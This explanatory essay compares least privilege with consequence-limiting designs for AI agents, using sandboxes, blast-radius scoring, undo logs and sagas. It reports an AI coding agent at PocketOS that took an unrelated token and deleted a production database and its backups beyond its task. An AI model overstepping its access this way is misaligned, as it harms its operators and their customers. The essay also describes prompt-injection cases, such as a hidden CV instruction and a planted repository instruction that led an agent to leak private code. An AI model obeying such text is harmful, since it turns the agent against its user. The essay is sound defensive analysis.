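# Limiting consequences instead of minimising privileges for open-ended AI agents

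## Why a fixed list of rights fits open-ended agents badly

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should have only the access rights needed for the task at hand. Security engineers have taught it since the 1970s, and it suits software that does one known job. It works less well for AI agents, because an agent takes whatever task its user types in, chooses its own steps, and acts on email, code, databases or payment systems, so nobody can list in advance the access it will need. Some engineers and researchers have therefore proposed focusing more on limiting the consequences of an agent's actions and less on restricting its access. They would contain each failure, allow only actions that can be undone, or count actions against a budget of risk or money. Others would keep least privilege but make it more flexible.

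### Rights, credentials and tool calls

An access right, or permission, allows one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading a file or deleting a database. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) writes a permission as a pair, an operation and a resource, and distinguishes it from grants and credentials, which are confused with it in everyday talk. A grant is the decision that confers permissions. A credential, such as a password or a token, lets the holder use them. A token is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests, and a server will normally accept a valid one from any sender. What an agent can do therefore depends on every credential it can reach, including those that nobody meant it to have.

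*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools repeatedly, in a loop, on a user's behalf. A tool call is one request to outside software. If a user asks for a text file summarising what recent emails say about an event, the agent might call a search tool, then a tool that fetches messages, then one that writes to disk. The model chooses these calls based on the user's one-sentence request. An agent is open-ended if it works this way on tasks that nobody had specified when its owner granted its rights.

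Such an agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, where someone plants text in that material to make the agent act against its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. David C thinks the flaw may never go away entirely. He advises designers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, and to assume that in the worst case an attacker can use the agent's tools directly, which would make the agent's rights matter even when its user is honest.

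### The rule of 1975 and the reason for it

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They added that it reduces the possible interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses less likely, and that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

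So the principle was a means of limiting consequences from the start. Someone who now proposes to limit consequences directly has the same aim as Saltzer and Schroeder had in 1975 and disagrees only about the method. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles "serve best as warnings", meaning that a design that breaks one should be checked carefully but may turn out to be fine. They thought it fairly easy to state who may do what if permissions don't change, but they called changes to authorization while the system runs "a severe complication". For example, an owner might withdraw access to a file that someone is using. Letting the user finish may leak sensitive data, but ending access at once may make the user's work fail.

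A fixed list of rights works when someone can write the list and its contents are a fair guide to the damage that could follow. Phone apps come close to meeting both conditions. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an Android app generally has a single purpose, so its developer can choose the permissions beforehand and show them to the user at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. Company staff fit less well. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), each employee would ideally get new rights for each task, but enterprises settled for roles, which are bundles of rights attached to a job, because nobody could re-provision a person that often. The paper argues that agents do not need the same compromise, since their tasks arrive as text from which software can compute a set of rights.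 The compromise was tolerable for people partly because, as Parkinson and colleagues note, those who hold excess rights mostly never use them.

### One agent, three tasks

Parkinson and colleagues work with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep their code in separate stores called repositories. The assistant's user has given it a common type of token with a broad scope. With this token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach.

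A user might first ask an agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which requires two read-only tools limited to that repository. The user then wants a failing build fixed, so the agent must be able to write code. The next task may concern a different repository, where rights over the first one don't help. If N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the smallest sets of rights sufficient for each task, a fixed list that serves all three must contain every right in any of them, N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ N₃, which is larger than each set alone. For an open-ended agent, the union must also cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet, so the only list sure to suffice is close to everything the user can do.

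Rights beyond those a task needs are dangerous. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction, planted in a public repository, led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that allowed the agent only to read the public repository would have prevented this, but it would also have made the next task impossible. The example supports the rule that rights should match the task, and the problem is that the list of rights is fixed while the tasks change.

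Setting new rights for each task is also risky. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on an issue, then asks it to summarise the same issue. The comment needs write access to one text box, and the summary needs no write access. But by the second request the agent has read a page that outsiders can write on, so hostile text may influence whatever works out the new rights. Wiping the agent's memory of the conversation would be safe, but it would also remove any useful context the agent had gathered.

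### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car hire firms, use to run their reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where it tests changes away from the live system. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in a post on X the following day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database that customers were using and, by Crane's account, the backups as well. The deletion took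 nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

Neither Crane nor Railway mentions an attacker or a planted instruction. This was an accident, the case Saltzer and Schroeder put first. Crane also published the agent's explanation, written afterwards, that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging. A model's later account of its own conduct is weak evidence of what caused it, and the command, which Crane also published, is better evidence.

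Reports differ on which credential the agent used. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, used it to delete the database, and then tracked down the backups in a separate step. Both parties to the incident contradict this. Crane's post shows a command sent to Railway's own server and identifies the credential as a Railway token that PocketOS had created to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also describes a long-lived Railway token stored on the user's machine. In both accounts, the agent made a single deletion call, which also affected the backups.

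Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that this one had account-wide access, the maximum, and that tokens for a single workspace or project existed, though Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Each has a point. According to Railway's technical documentation, *Public API*, as it stood in December 2026, its account, workspace and project tokens differ in which resources they can reach. A project token tied to the staging environment would have protected the live database. But strict least privilege called for a token that could change domains and could not delete storage, and Railway's standard types do not include one.

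The loss looked far worse on the Saturday than it turned out to be. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old, so later reservations and new customer accounts were missing, and people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab later reported the customer "back up with all their data". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the restoration, which took about half an hour once the two were in contact. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had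 made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface, but does not say which copy the company restored from. Retellings that stop at Crane's first post therefore overstate the permanent damage. The residual loss, meaning what remains after every available recovery, was the disruption to the rental firms and a weekend of emergency work.

Railway's repair limited the consequences of a deletion without limiting the right to delete. A customer who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it, while the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Within days Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs. An agent with the same overbroad token could still send the command, but its owner would now have two days to reverse it. The token would also still reach everything else in the account, and a delay on deletion does not stop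 an agent from reading data and passing it on. Crane had asked for changes of both kinds: tokens limited by operation, environment and resource, but also confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and backups outside the blast radius, which is the range of things that one mistake can damage before something stops it.

### Four questions for any such rule

The right safeguard is easy to design for an accident that has already happened, but a general rule, whether it limits rights or consequences, has to handle tasks and mistakes its author never saw. Four questions help in judging how well it can do that.

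1. Does the rule give one answer about a given action?
2. Can someone check it before the action?
3. Can someone check it afterwards?
4. Does it still hold when many actions, or many agents, add up?

Under least privilege, a list of rights settles whether an agent may perform a given operation on a given resource, but it is less clear whether the list is the *least* one. Two different sets of rights can each be enough for a job while neither contains the other. For example, an agent might repair a build by editing the code or by changing a setting, and each method needs a right that the other does not. People can also disagree about how far the job extends. Rules about consequences can be unclear in the same way. On 24 April, whether deleting a Railway volume counted as reversible depended on the route the command took and on copies that Crane did not know Railway held.

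Lists of rights are strongest at checking actions beforehand. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires every access to be checked for authority, and a server can do that by lookup, without any information about the request's purpose. But PocketOS's destructive command passed this check because the token was valid and carried the right to delete. Somebody would have had to ask whether the task needed that right, and an agent has no fixed code to inspect for the answer. Limiting harm is harder than looking up a right because it requires a forecast of what the action will do.

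Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated checks after the event with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. They thought computers seldom allow this kind of detection, because a clever intruder can undo the damage and alter the records. A trustworthy log of tool calls would at least show which rights an agent used. Measuring the harm takes longer, as when Crane waited 30 hours.

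Whether a rule limits permissions or harm, it can miss the combined effect of things it allows individually. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, observes that an agent may have no access to sensitive data but have the authority to approve another agent's access, so a reviewer who checks permissions one at a time finds nothing wrong. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar point about a single agent that combines private data, untrusted text and a channel to the outside world, where the danger comes from having all three together. A limit on harm that allows any payment below $100 also allows a thousand payments of $99, and ten agents with a cap of $1,000 each can lose $10,000 between them.

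## Containment, or limiting how far one failure can reach

Containment means dividing a system so that a failure in one part cannot spread to the rest. Engineers assume that something will go wrong and ask how far the damage could reach. The method suits open-ended agents because engineers do not need to know which task an agent will receive or which mistake it will make.

Containment assumes that agents will sometimes fail, and they fail often enough to justify that assumption. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites the Gray Swan IPI Arena, a public prompt injection competition in which attackers got all 13 leading models to follow planted instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Even at the lowest rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them has a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

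The owner may not notice the failure from the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues built 328 tasks, each with a planted risk, and ran them on 20 combinations of a model and its surrounding software. Agents behaved unsafely in 68.0% of the 6,560 runs, and in 66.22% they both behaved unsafely and finished the task. The tasks were designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, so the figures do not estimate everyday rates, but they suggest that finishing a task is poor evidence that the agent behaved safely.

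### Cells, accounts and staged changes

Cloud companies have planned for failures for years, because one fault in a shared service can cut off thousands of customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares this architecture to a ship's bulkheads, the walls that confine water from a hull breach to one compartment. A cell is a complete copy of a service that serves only some of the customers and shares no data with other cells. A router sends each request to the right cell, for example by customer number. If ten cells split the traffic equally and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected. This doesn't necessarily require more machines, since 30 servers can be divided into several cells instead of running as one group.

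The wall between cells contains even faults that nobody has diagnosed, such as a bad update or a corrupted request that crashes whatever handles it. But the cells still share a router and a control plane, which is the software that creates cells and moves customers between them. AWS wants the router to be as simple as possible and to do nothing except route requests.

Companies can draw a similar line around a whole cloud account. AWS recommends separate accounts for testing and for live systems, so that a misconfiguration or an attack in one stays there. It also describes sandbox accounts, which give staff the greatest freedom to experiment and typically have no connection to the company's services or internal data. Advocates of containment want to give agents similarly wide freedom inside a space where little can go wrong. This still restricts rights, and AWS says separate accounts fit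 the principle of least privilege. But the owner sets the limits for a whole environment and can do so before knowing the task.

Cells usually run the same software, so operators release updates in stages to avoid an error that could break every cell at once. According to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, Amazon typically waits at least one hour after the new version reaches a single server, at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions, and two to four hours after each later wave. A full release can take four or five business days. Amazon may also require a minimum amount of traffic during the wait, such as 100 requests to a given function, because waiting does not test code that nobody uses. Within a region, AWS's *Implement change* lists as one of the company's most important rules that a release should avoid changing several Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data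 centres, at the same time.

Rolling out a change in stages limits the damage only if someone notices the trouble and stops the rollout. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident that had ended by 1 October 2026, in which a rolling update overloaded a control service in one region after another until engineers paused the update.

### Shuffle sharding

Amazon's engineers used shuffle-sharding to make the compartments smaller without adding servers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives the example of eight servers and a customer whose requests crash any server that handles them. If all eight servers serve everyone, those requests can crash one server after another until the whole service is down. If the operator splits the servers into four fixed pairs, the customer can take down only one pair, which cuts off a quarter of all customers.

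Shuffle sharding lets the pairs overlap. One customer might get servers 1 and 4, another 1 and 8. Eight servers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs. Suppose the operator spreads customers evenly over these, and the harmful customer has servers 1 and 4. Then:

- 1 pair contains both crashed servers, so 1/28 of customers (3.6%) lose service completely.
- 12 pairs contain one crashed server and one working server.
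- 15 pairs contain neither.

The customers in those 12 pairs, 43% of the total, keep their service only if their software tries the other server when the first does not answer. The surviving servers also need enough spare capacity for the extra work.

AWS designed Route 53, its DNS service, to limit how far an attack on one customer can reach. DNS turns names such as amazon.com into network addresses, and attackers often flood its servers with traffic. AWS arranged Route 53 as 2,048 virtual servers and gave each customer's domain a set of four, out of about 730 billion possible sets. No two domains share more than two servers, so an attack on one domain leaves every other domain with at least two working servers.

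The advantage shrinks quickly when several customers cause trouble at once. If no two harmful customers share a server, the loss in the eight-server example grows as follows.

| Harmful customers | Servers down | Customers cut off, fixed pairs | Customers cut off, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 21% |
| 3 | 6 | 75% | 54% |
| 4 | 8 | 100% | 100% |

So shuffle sharding is excellent against one bad customer and useless against four well-placed ones. It relies on failures being rare and unrelated.

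### The outage of October 2025

Compartments that look separate on a diagram can all depend on the same component. In October 2025, a fault in one such shared component disrupted a large part of AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to the software that maintains the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services rely.

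One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans listing the addresses DynamoDB should use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans. Each copy ran independently in a different Availability Zone, so that the failure of one zone would not stop the updates. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional record, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The other Enactor then ran a routine clean-up, which deleted the old plan as out of date and left the record empty. The inconsistency also stopped all three Enactors from making further updates, so staff had to repair it by hand.

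The three Enactors were in separate locations but wrote to the same record. Restoring the DNS information took until 2:25 a.m., and knock-on failures in other services lasted until 2:20 that afternoon. The failure also reached other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not use a common type of login to run queries in Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, because Redshift looked up those users through a service in Northern Virginia.

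Some of the damage came from a safety mechanism. Health checks on network equipment gave false alarms, and automation responded by taking working capacity out of service. AWS is adding a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Engineers can set such a limit without predicting the next false alarm, and an owner could limit an agent's deletions in the same way.

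Staged rollout can miss a fault that isn't triggered during the waiting period. This happened in Google's outage of 12 June 2025, according to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025). Google had released new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. When one arrived with some fields blank, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the software crashed everywhere. Similarly, an outage of Microsoft's office software reached 74 countries in November 2026. Microsoft blamed a defect that had been dormant since July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

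Changes to data and settings need to be released in stages as much as changes to code do. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, reported after an outage in February 2026 that any change to its list of customers' addresses reached its global network immediately. It is changing this under a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". An owner of many agents faces a similar risk from anything the agents share, such as instructions or memory, because one bad entry can reach every agent at once.

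### The same walls around an agent

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes containment for agents as a set of nested limits. The innermost is a process sandbox, followed by limits on files and network access, then rate limits, and finally a spending cap.

A **process sandbox** uses the operating system to confine the program that runs the agent and any program it starts. The operating system enforces these limits outside the model, so they still apply if a planted instruction misleads the model.

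**File limits.** The agent can change files only in certain folders. In one of Jarmak's test systems, the code belonged to a different user account, so the operating system refused the agent's attempts to change it. Asking the agent in the prompt not to change the code would not have removed its ability to do so.

The owner can set **network limits** that block outside connections or allow only a few addresses. Jarmak's tool CodeProbe runs scripts from strangers' repositories only inside a container (an isolated environment) with networking switched off. It also stores the isolation settings with each result so that later readers can look them up.

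**Rate limits** cap how many requests a service accepts in a given time. They slow down a runaway loop but don't limit the damage from a single large mistake. AWS sets its quotas and request limits per account, so an owner who splits the work across ten accounts gets ten allowances.

**Separate credentials.** A sandbox on a laptop can't limit what an agent does on a remote server that accepts its token. Jarmak therefore recommends giving the agent a read-only identity for everyday work and short-lived credentials for specific changes. An agent investigating a failed software release could read the logs and settings, then request permission to roll one named service back to one named version. The credential would expire after that call. One organisation found that agents with too little read access made decisions from incomplete information. But broad read access carries its own risk, because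 an agent may leak anything it can read through what it writes.

**Backups outside the failure domain.** A failure domain is a set of components that can all fail from the same cause. If one credential can delete both a database and its backups, they share a failure domain, even if they are on different continents. Jarmak's rule is that no credential available to the agent should be able to delete or rewrite backups, or shorten their retention period. The agent can still check when the last backup ran. The rule must also cover indirect routes, such as a stored administrator password or a helper service that would delete a backup on the agent's behalf.

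Jarmak suggests testing such boundaries by checking that the everyday identity fails when it attempts a forbidden change, and that the temporary credential can make its one permitted change but not similar destructive ones. Owners need to repeat the tests whenever a role or tool changes, because the change may allow something the boundary used to block.

### Sandboxes in place of approval prompts

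Many coding agents ask a person to approve risky actions. Too many requests lead users to click "approve" without reading, which Huang and Zhou call approval fatigue, while too few let irreversible damage through. A sandbox can ease this tradeoff by limiting the damage an agent can do. Huang and Zhou explain that this limit makes possible the "full-auto" mode in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. Anthropic's Claude Code has five permission levels, ranging from asking about every dangerous action to never asking.

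The argument for replacing approval prompts with a sandbox holds only for actions the sandbox restricts. A person who has already approved dozens of requests may approve the next one without reading it, whereas a file limit applies to every write. An agent that works on a copy of the code, without a network connection, can ruin only the copy. But the user often needs the agent to install software or update a live service, and the access this requires also lets the agent do damage outside the sandbox. Huang and Zhou see the main difficulty as finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job. An open-ended agent's job changes with every request, so the right restrictions change too.

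Nobody has yet measured these safeguards well. Jarmak found no controlled comparison of the containment practices in the book, and the direct support for keeping recovery outside the failure domain comes from two practitioners' accounts. The case for the safeguards rests mainly on how they work, and in places that case is strong. For example, a program without permission to delete a file cannot delete it, even if nobody knows how often it would have tried.

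### A formal definition of blast radius

Muruaga turns the idea into mathematics for systems in which a person gives an agent a task and the agent passes parts of it to sub-agents. Software outside the models tracks this chain, p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, where p₀ is the person. The maximal blast radius of any member pᵢ is a set of resources:

BRmax(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βmax(pᵢ) − βconsumed(pᵢ)}

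R(pᵢ) is the set of resources that pᵢ may use. Each resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. βmax(pᵢ) is the maximum total score that pᵢ may use up, and βconsumed(pᵢ) is the amount it has already used. A resource is within the blast radius if pᵢ may use it and its score is no greater than βmax(pᵢ) − βconsumed(pᵢ).

Each score is a weighted average of three judgments, also on a scale from 0 to 1: how many people or systems the resource affects, how hard a change would be to reverse, and how sensitive the data is. The default weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Muruaga's example of a production database gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 0.88. A shared team document gets 0.40 and a calendar entry 0.14. By default, the ceiling also falls by 30% at each handover. Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 1, has used none of it, and has permission to use all three resources. It can reach the database,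 but its sub-agent, with a ceiling of 0.7, can reach only the document and the calendar entry.

The paper proves that the blast radius never grows along the chain (BRmax(pᵢ) ⊆ BRmax(pᵢ₋₁)). A sub-agent's permitted resources are a subset of its parent's. Its ceiling is no higher, and it inherits at least as much consumption, so it can consume no more than its parent still can. Any resource that the sub-agent is permitted to use and can use within its ceiling is therefore also available to its parent. If an attacker takes over a sub-agent deep in the chain, that sub-agent's position limits what the attacker can reach.

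This depends on the software keeping the counts correctly. If the parent goes on spending after the handover, for example, the software must raise the child's count to match. The theorem also allows the blast radius to stay the same at every step, so the ceiling shrinks only under settings such as the 30% reduction.

A larger gap lies between the scores and real harm. Administrators assign the scores when they set up the system, and the proof needs only that everyone in the chain uses the same ones. If somebody scored a production database at 0.1 by mistake, the theorem would still hold, and a sub-agent with a tiny remaining budget could reach it. The score also belongs to the resource and not to the operation, so reading a database and deleting it look the same in this count. (A separate check, which decides when a person must approve, does score individual actions.)

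The theorem covers one chain at a time. An agent that starts ten sub-agents starts ten chains, and the proof does not require them to share a count. If each sub-agent spends 0.40 on the team document, the total is 4.0, four times the parent's ceiling of 1, even though each chain satisfies the theorem. To cap the total, an owner would also need a count shared across the chains.

Muruaga tested the software on 99 chains of two to eight handovers, and all of them behaved as predicted. These tests check that the software follows its rules, but not whether 0.88 is the right number for a database. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the wider system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which need a combination of actions, mainly by banning certain combinations. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded, because each used a single action that the agent had permission to take. The protection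 also lowered the agent's task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points on 949 test cases from another benchmark, even with a simulated person available to approve requests.

### Where agents differ from ships and servers

Running agents in separate compartments stops one agent from damaging another's compartment, but it doesn't prevent them all from failing at once. Copies of one model can easily make the same mistake. For example, ten agents might run in separate compartments, each with a 1% chance of doing serious damage on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. If their failures always share a cause, such as a web page with a planted instruction that all of them read, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, 0.1 a day.

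Owners can reduce this risk with a staged rollout, for instance by moving a few agents to a new model and waiting before moving the rest. Using one agent to check another helps less than it might seem to because, as Jarmak warns, both may share the same training biases or rely on the same misleading documents. Jarmak recommends that the reviewing agent inspect the actual changes and run tests instead of assessing the other agent's account of them.

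Agents also cross boundaries as part of their work. AWS advises engineers to divide a service where its parts interact least, but a personal assistant's most useful tasks often span several systems. For example, it might read an invoice in an email and enter it in the accounts. It needs credentials for both systems, so a mistake or a planted instruction in one can cause damage in the other. Strictly separating email from accounts would contain the failure but also prevent the task. I think this is the most serious problem for containment as a general rule for open-ended agents, because the owner can't decide where to put the boundary without knowing what the agent will be asked to do.

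Containment cannot limit some actions once they are taken, because their whole effect is outside the system. A sent email is on someone else's computer, and a payment is in someone else's account. Muruaga's example scores give an external email the maximum of 1.0 for irreversibility, higher than the production database. The owner can block such actions, slow them down or require approval for them. After the agent has acted, the owner depends on the recipient's goodwill or on some arrangement for putting things right.

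### What containment would have changed at PocketOS

Several of these limits would have done little at PocketOS, where the coding agent found a token and deleted the live database through the hosting company, Railway. A rate limit would have allowed the deletion because it took only one command. A network limit might have allowed it too, if the agent's ordinary work in the staging environment required a connection to Railway. A file limit would have stopped the agent only if it covered the file containing the token.

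Separate accounts for staging and live systems would have helped more, but only if the token had belonged to the staging account. The token was meant for managing web addresses, some of which presumably belonged to the live service, so it might have come from the live account anyway. To make the separation work, PocketOS would also have had to keep every live credential off the machine where the agent ran.

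Backups offered the most dependable protection because nobody had to foresee how the deletion would happen. If PocketOS had made a daily copy in an account that neither the agent nor the Railway token could reach, Crane could have started restoring it at once and lost at most a day of bookings. Railway's own disaster backups did not give him this option because he needed the company's help to use them. An independent copy would have removed most of the 30-hour wait, though the rental firms would still have had no bookings system until the restoration finished.

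## Recovery, or allowing what can be undone

An owner can also let an agent take any action that someone can undo, and require approval only for the rest. A coding agent could then rewrite files, change settings and restart servers without asking, but would need approval to email customers. The owner does not have to know the task in advance, because the chance of restoring a deleted file depends on the storage system, not on why the agent deleted it.

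The strongest argument for this rule is that it saves time. Suppose that approving an action takes a person 30 seconds, the agent gets one action in a hundred wrong, and undoing a mistake takes ten minutes. Approving everything takes 30 seconds per action, while allowing everything and repairing the mistakes takes an average of 0.01 × 600 = 6 seconds per action. If a repair took an eight-hour working day, the average would be 288 seconds, and approval would be faster. A mistake that nobody can repair has no repair time to compare, so a person's attention is best spent on actions that could cause one. The calculation assumes that someone notices the mistake while a repair is still possible.

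### Snapshots and undo logs

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. If an agent causes damage, the owner can restore the copy without working out what the agent did. But the copy has to include everything the agent changed. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cordon*, using 15 trials of scripted failures by an agent working on files. Restoring the files with Git, a tool that tracks versions of code, left a median of 73 differences from the original, mainly because Git restores only the files it tracks. None of the 15 trials could continue correctly afterwards. A more thorough Git clean-up removed the leftover files but still failed in three trials because it did not restore a file's permissions. Their own system, Cordon, left no differences and passed all 15 trials.

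Restoring a snapshot also erases good work done since, including other people's. An undo log avoids this by recording each change and reversing only those the agent made. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, used such a log for a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. One agent attempts a repair of up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything. Software then compares the severity of the fault before and after, using the formula

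μ = w₁ × (alerts) + w₂ × (broken service guarantees) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

where the weights w are positive. If μ has risen, or the whole system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. In one example, a repair that installs a faulty version of a program raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

The paper proves that the severity after any attempt never exceeds its starting level, because any attempt that makes things worse is reversed. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and it covers only the state between attempts. Customers would still experience a severity of 30 while the faulty version was running, and undoing the installation would not complete the requests that had failed.

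STRATUS is also the best evidence that undo makes an agent more useful. Running on GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed repairs and retry. It solved two with a single attempt. When it could retry but not undo, it solved three, because failed repairs left the system harder to fix. The sample is small and the model is now old. STRATUS also took 812 seconds per problem on average, against 73 for the single attempt. On a second benchmark it solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight problems it exploited a planted fault that cleared when a component restarted, which a real misconfiguration would not do.

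### Holding an effect until it is safe

Some effects can't be undone but can be delayed. Email programs with an "undo send" button, for example, hold each message for a few seconds before sending it. Database engineers call the moment when a change becomes permanent a commit, and several agent systems delay the commit until software has checked the agent's work.

Cordon delays the effects of an agent's actions for a whole task. The agent changes a shadow copy of the user's files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce each change or message. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the changes, messages and records together, then either applies the changes to the user's files and sends the messages, or discards both.

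Checking the whole task can catch harm that checking each step separately would miss. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain a secret key, summarise them, and prepare a Slack message for its team. Each step is normal, but the message may leak the key. Similarly, a sandbox allows a clean-up command that stays inside a folder where the agent may delete files. Cordon counts the pending deletions, finds more than its policy allows, and cancels them.

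Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all of them. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon is meant to catch, so the result shows that the design works as intended but not how it would handle risks outside its policy. Cordon did not lower the success rate on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

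Delay becomes harder when several agents share the same data, because one may act on information that another is about to change. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, group related tool calls into a transaction and give each transaction T a number, e(T), that marks its place in the order. Every resource r, such as a customer's order, has a counter called frontier(r). The counter reaches a given number only after every earlier transaction that uses the resource has finished. Atomix commits T only if

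frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change.

If another agent has changed something that T read, Atomix cancels T and tries again with the new information.

Atomix carries out reversible actions at once and keeps instructions for undoing them, but holds emails and money transfers until the commit. In one test, agents tried to send 500 emails as part of tasks that then failed or were no longer wanted. Atomix sent none of these, and it sent all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks. A system that relied only on undoing past actions sent 400 of the unwanted emails, and one that restored the agent's earlier state and ran it again sent 200. But Atomix's protection depends on someone labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled email, Atomix sent 300 of the unwanted emails.

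### Sagas

An agent can't always wait, because it may need the result of one step to choose the next. For example, it might need a confirmed flight before it can pick hotel dates. In that case it can act at once and keep a way to cancel.

This idea comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, who were working on databases. Some database jobs ran for hours or days, and locked data that other users needed until they finished. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a job into smaller transactions, T₁, T₂, … Tₙ, each of which commits on its own. For each Tᵢ, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, Cᵢ, that cancels its effect. The system guarantees that it will run either the full sequence

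T₁, T₂, … Tₙ

or, if the job stops after step j,

T₁, T₂, … Tⱼ, Cⱼ, … C₂, C₁.

For example, suppose an agent is booking a trip in four steps:

1. T₁ books a $300 flight with free cancellation.
2. T₂ books a $400 hotel room with a $40 cancellation fee.
3. T₃ tries to hire a car, but the company has none left.
4. T₄ would email the itinerary to the traveller's family.

T₃ has failed, so the system runs C₂, which cancels the hotel and recovers $360, and then C₁, which cancels the flight and recovers $300. T₄ never runs, so the full sequence is T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁, and the residual loss is $40. Undoing the steps in reverse order matters if a later step depends on an earlier one. For example, if the hotel had given a discount to people with a flight booking, cancelling the flight first might have led it to charge the full price.

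Compensation reverses a transaction's own effect without restoring the earlier state. Suppose the flight had 100 reservations before T₁ and 101 after it, and then another customer booked, making 102. C₁ must subtract one, leaving 101. If it restored the old figure of 100, it would erase the other customer's reservation. Garcia-Molina and Salem also warned that other transactions may read the temporary booking, and that the system does not notify them when it is cancelled. For example, a customer might have found the flight full because of that booking and gone elsewhere.

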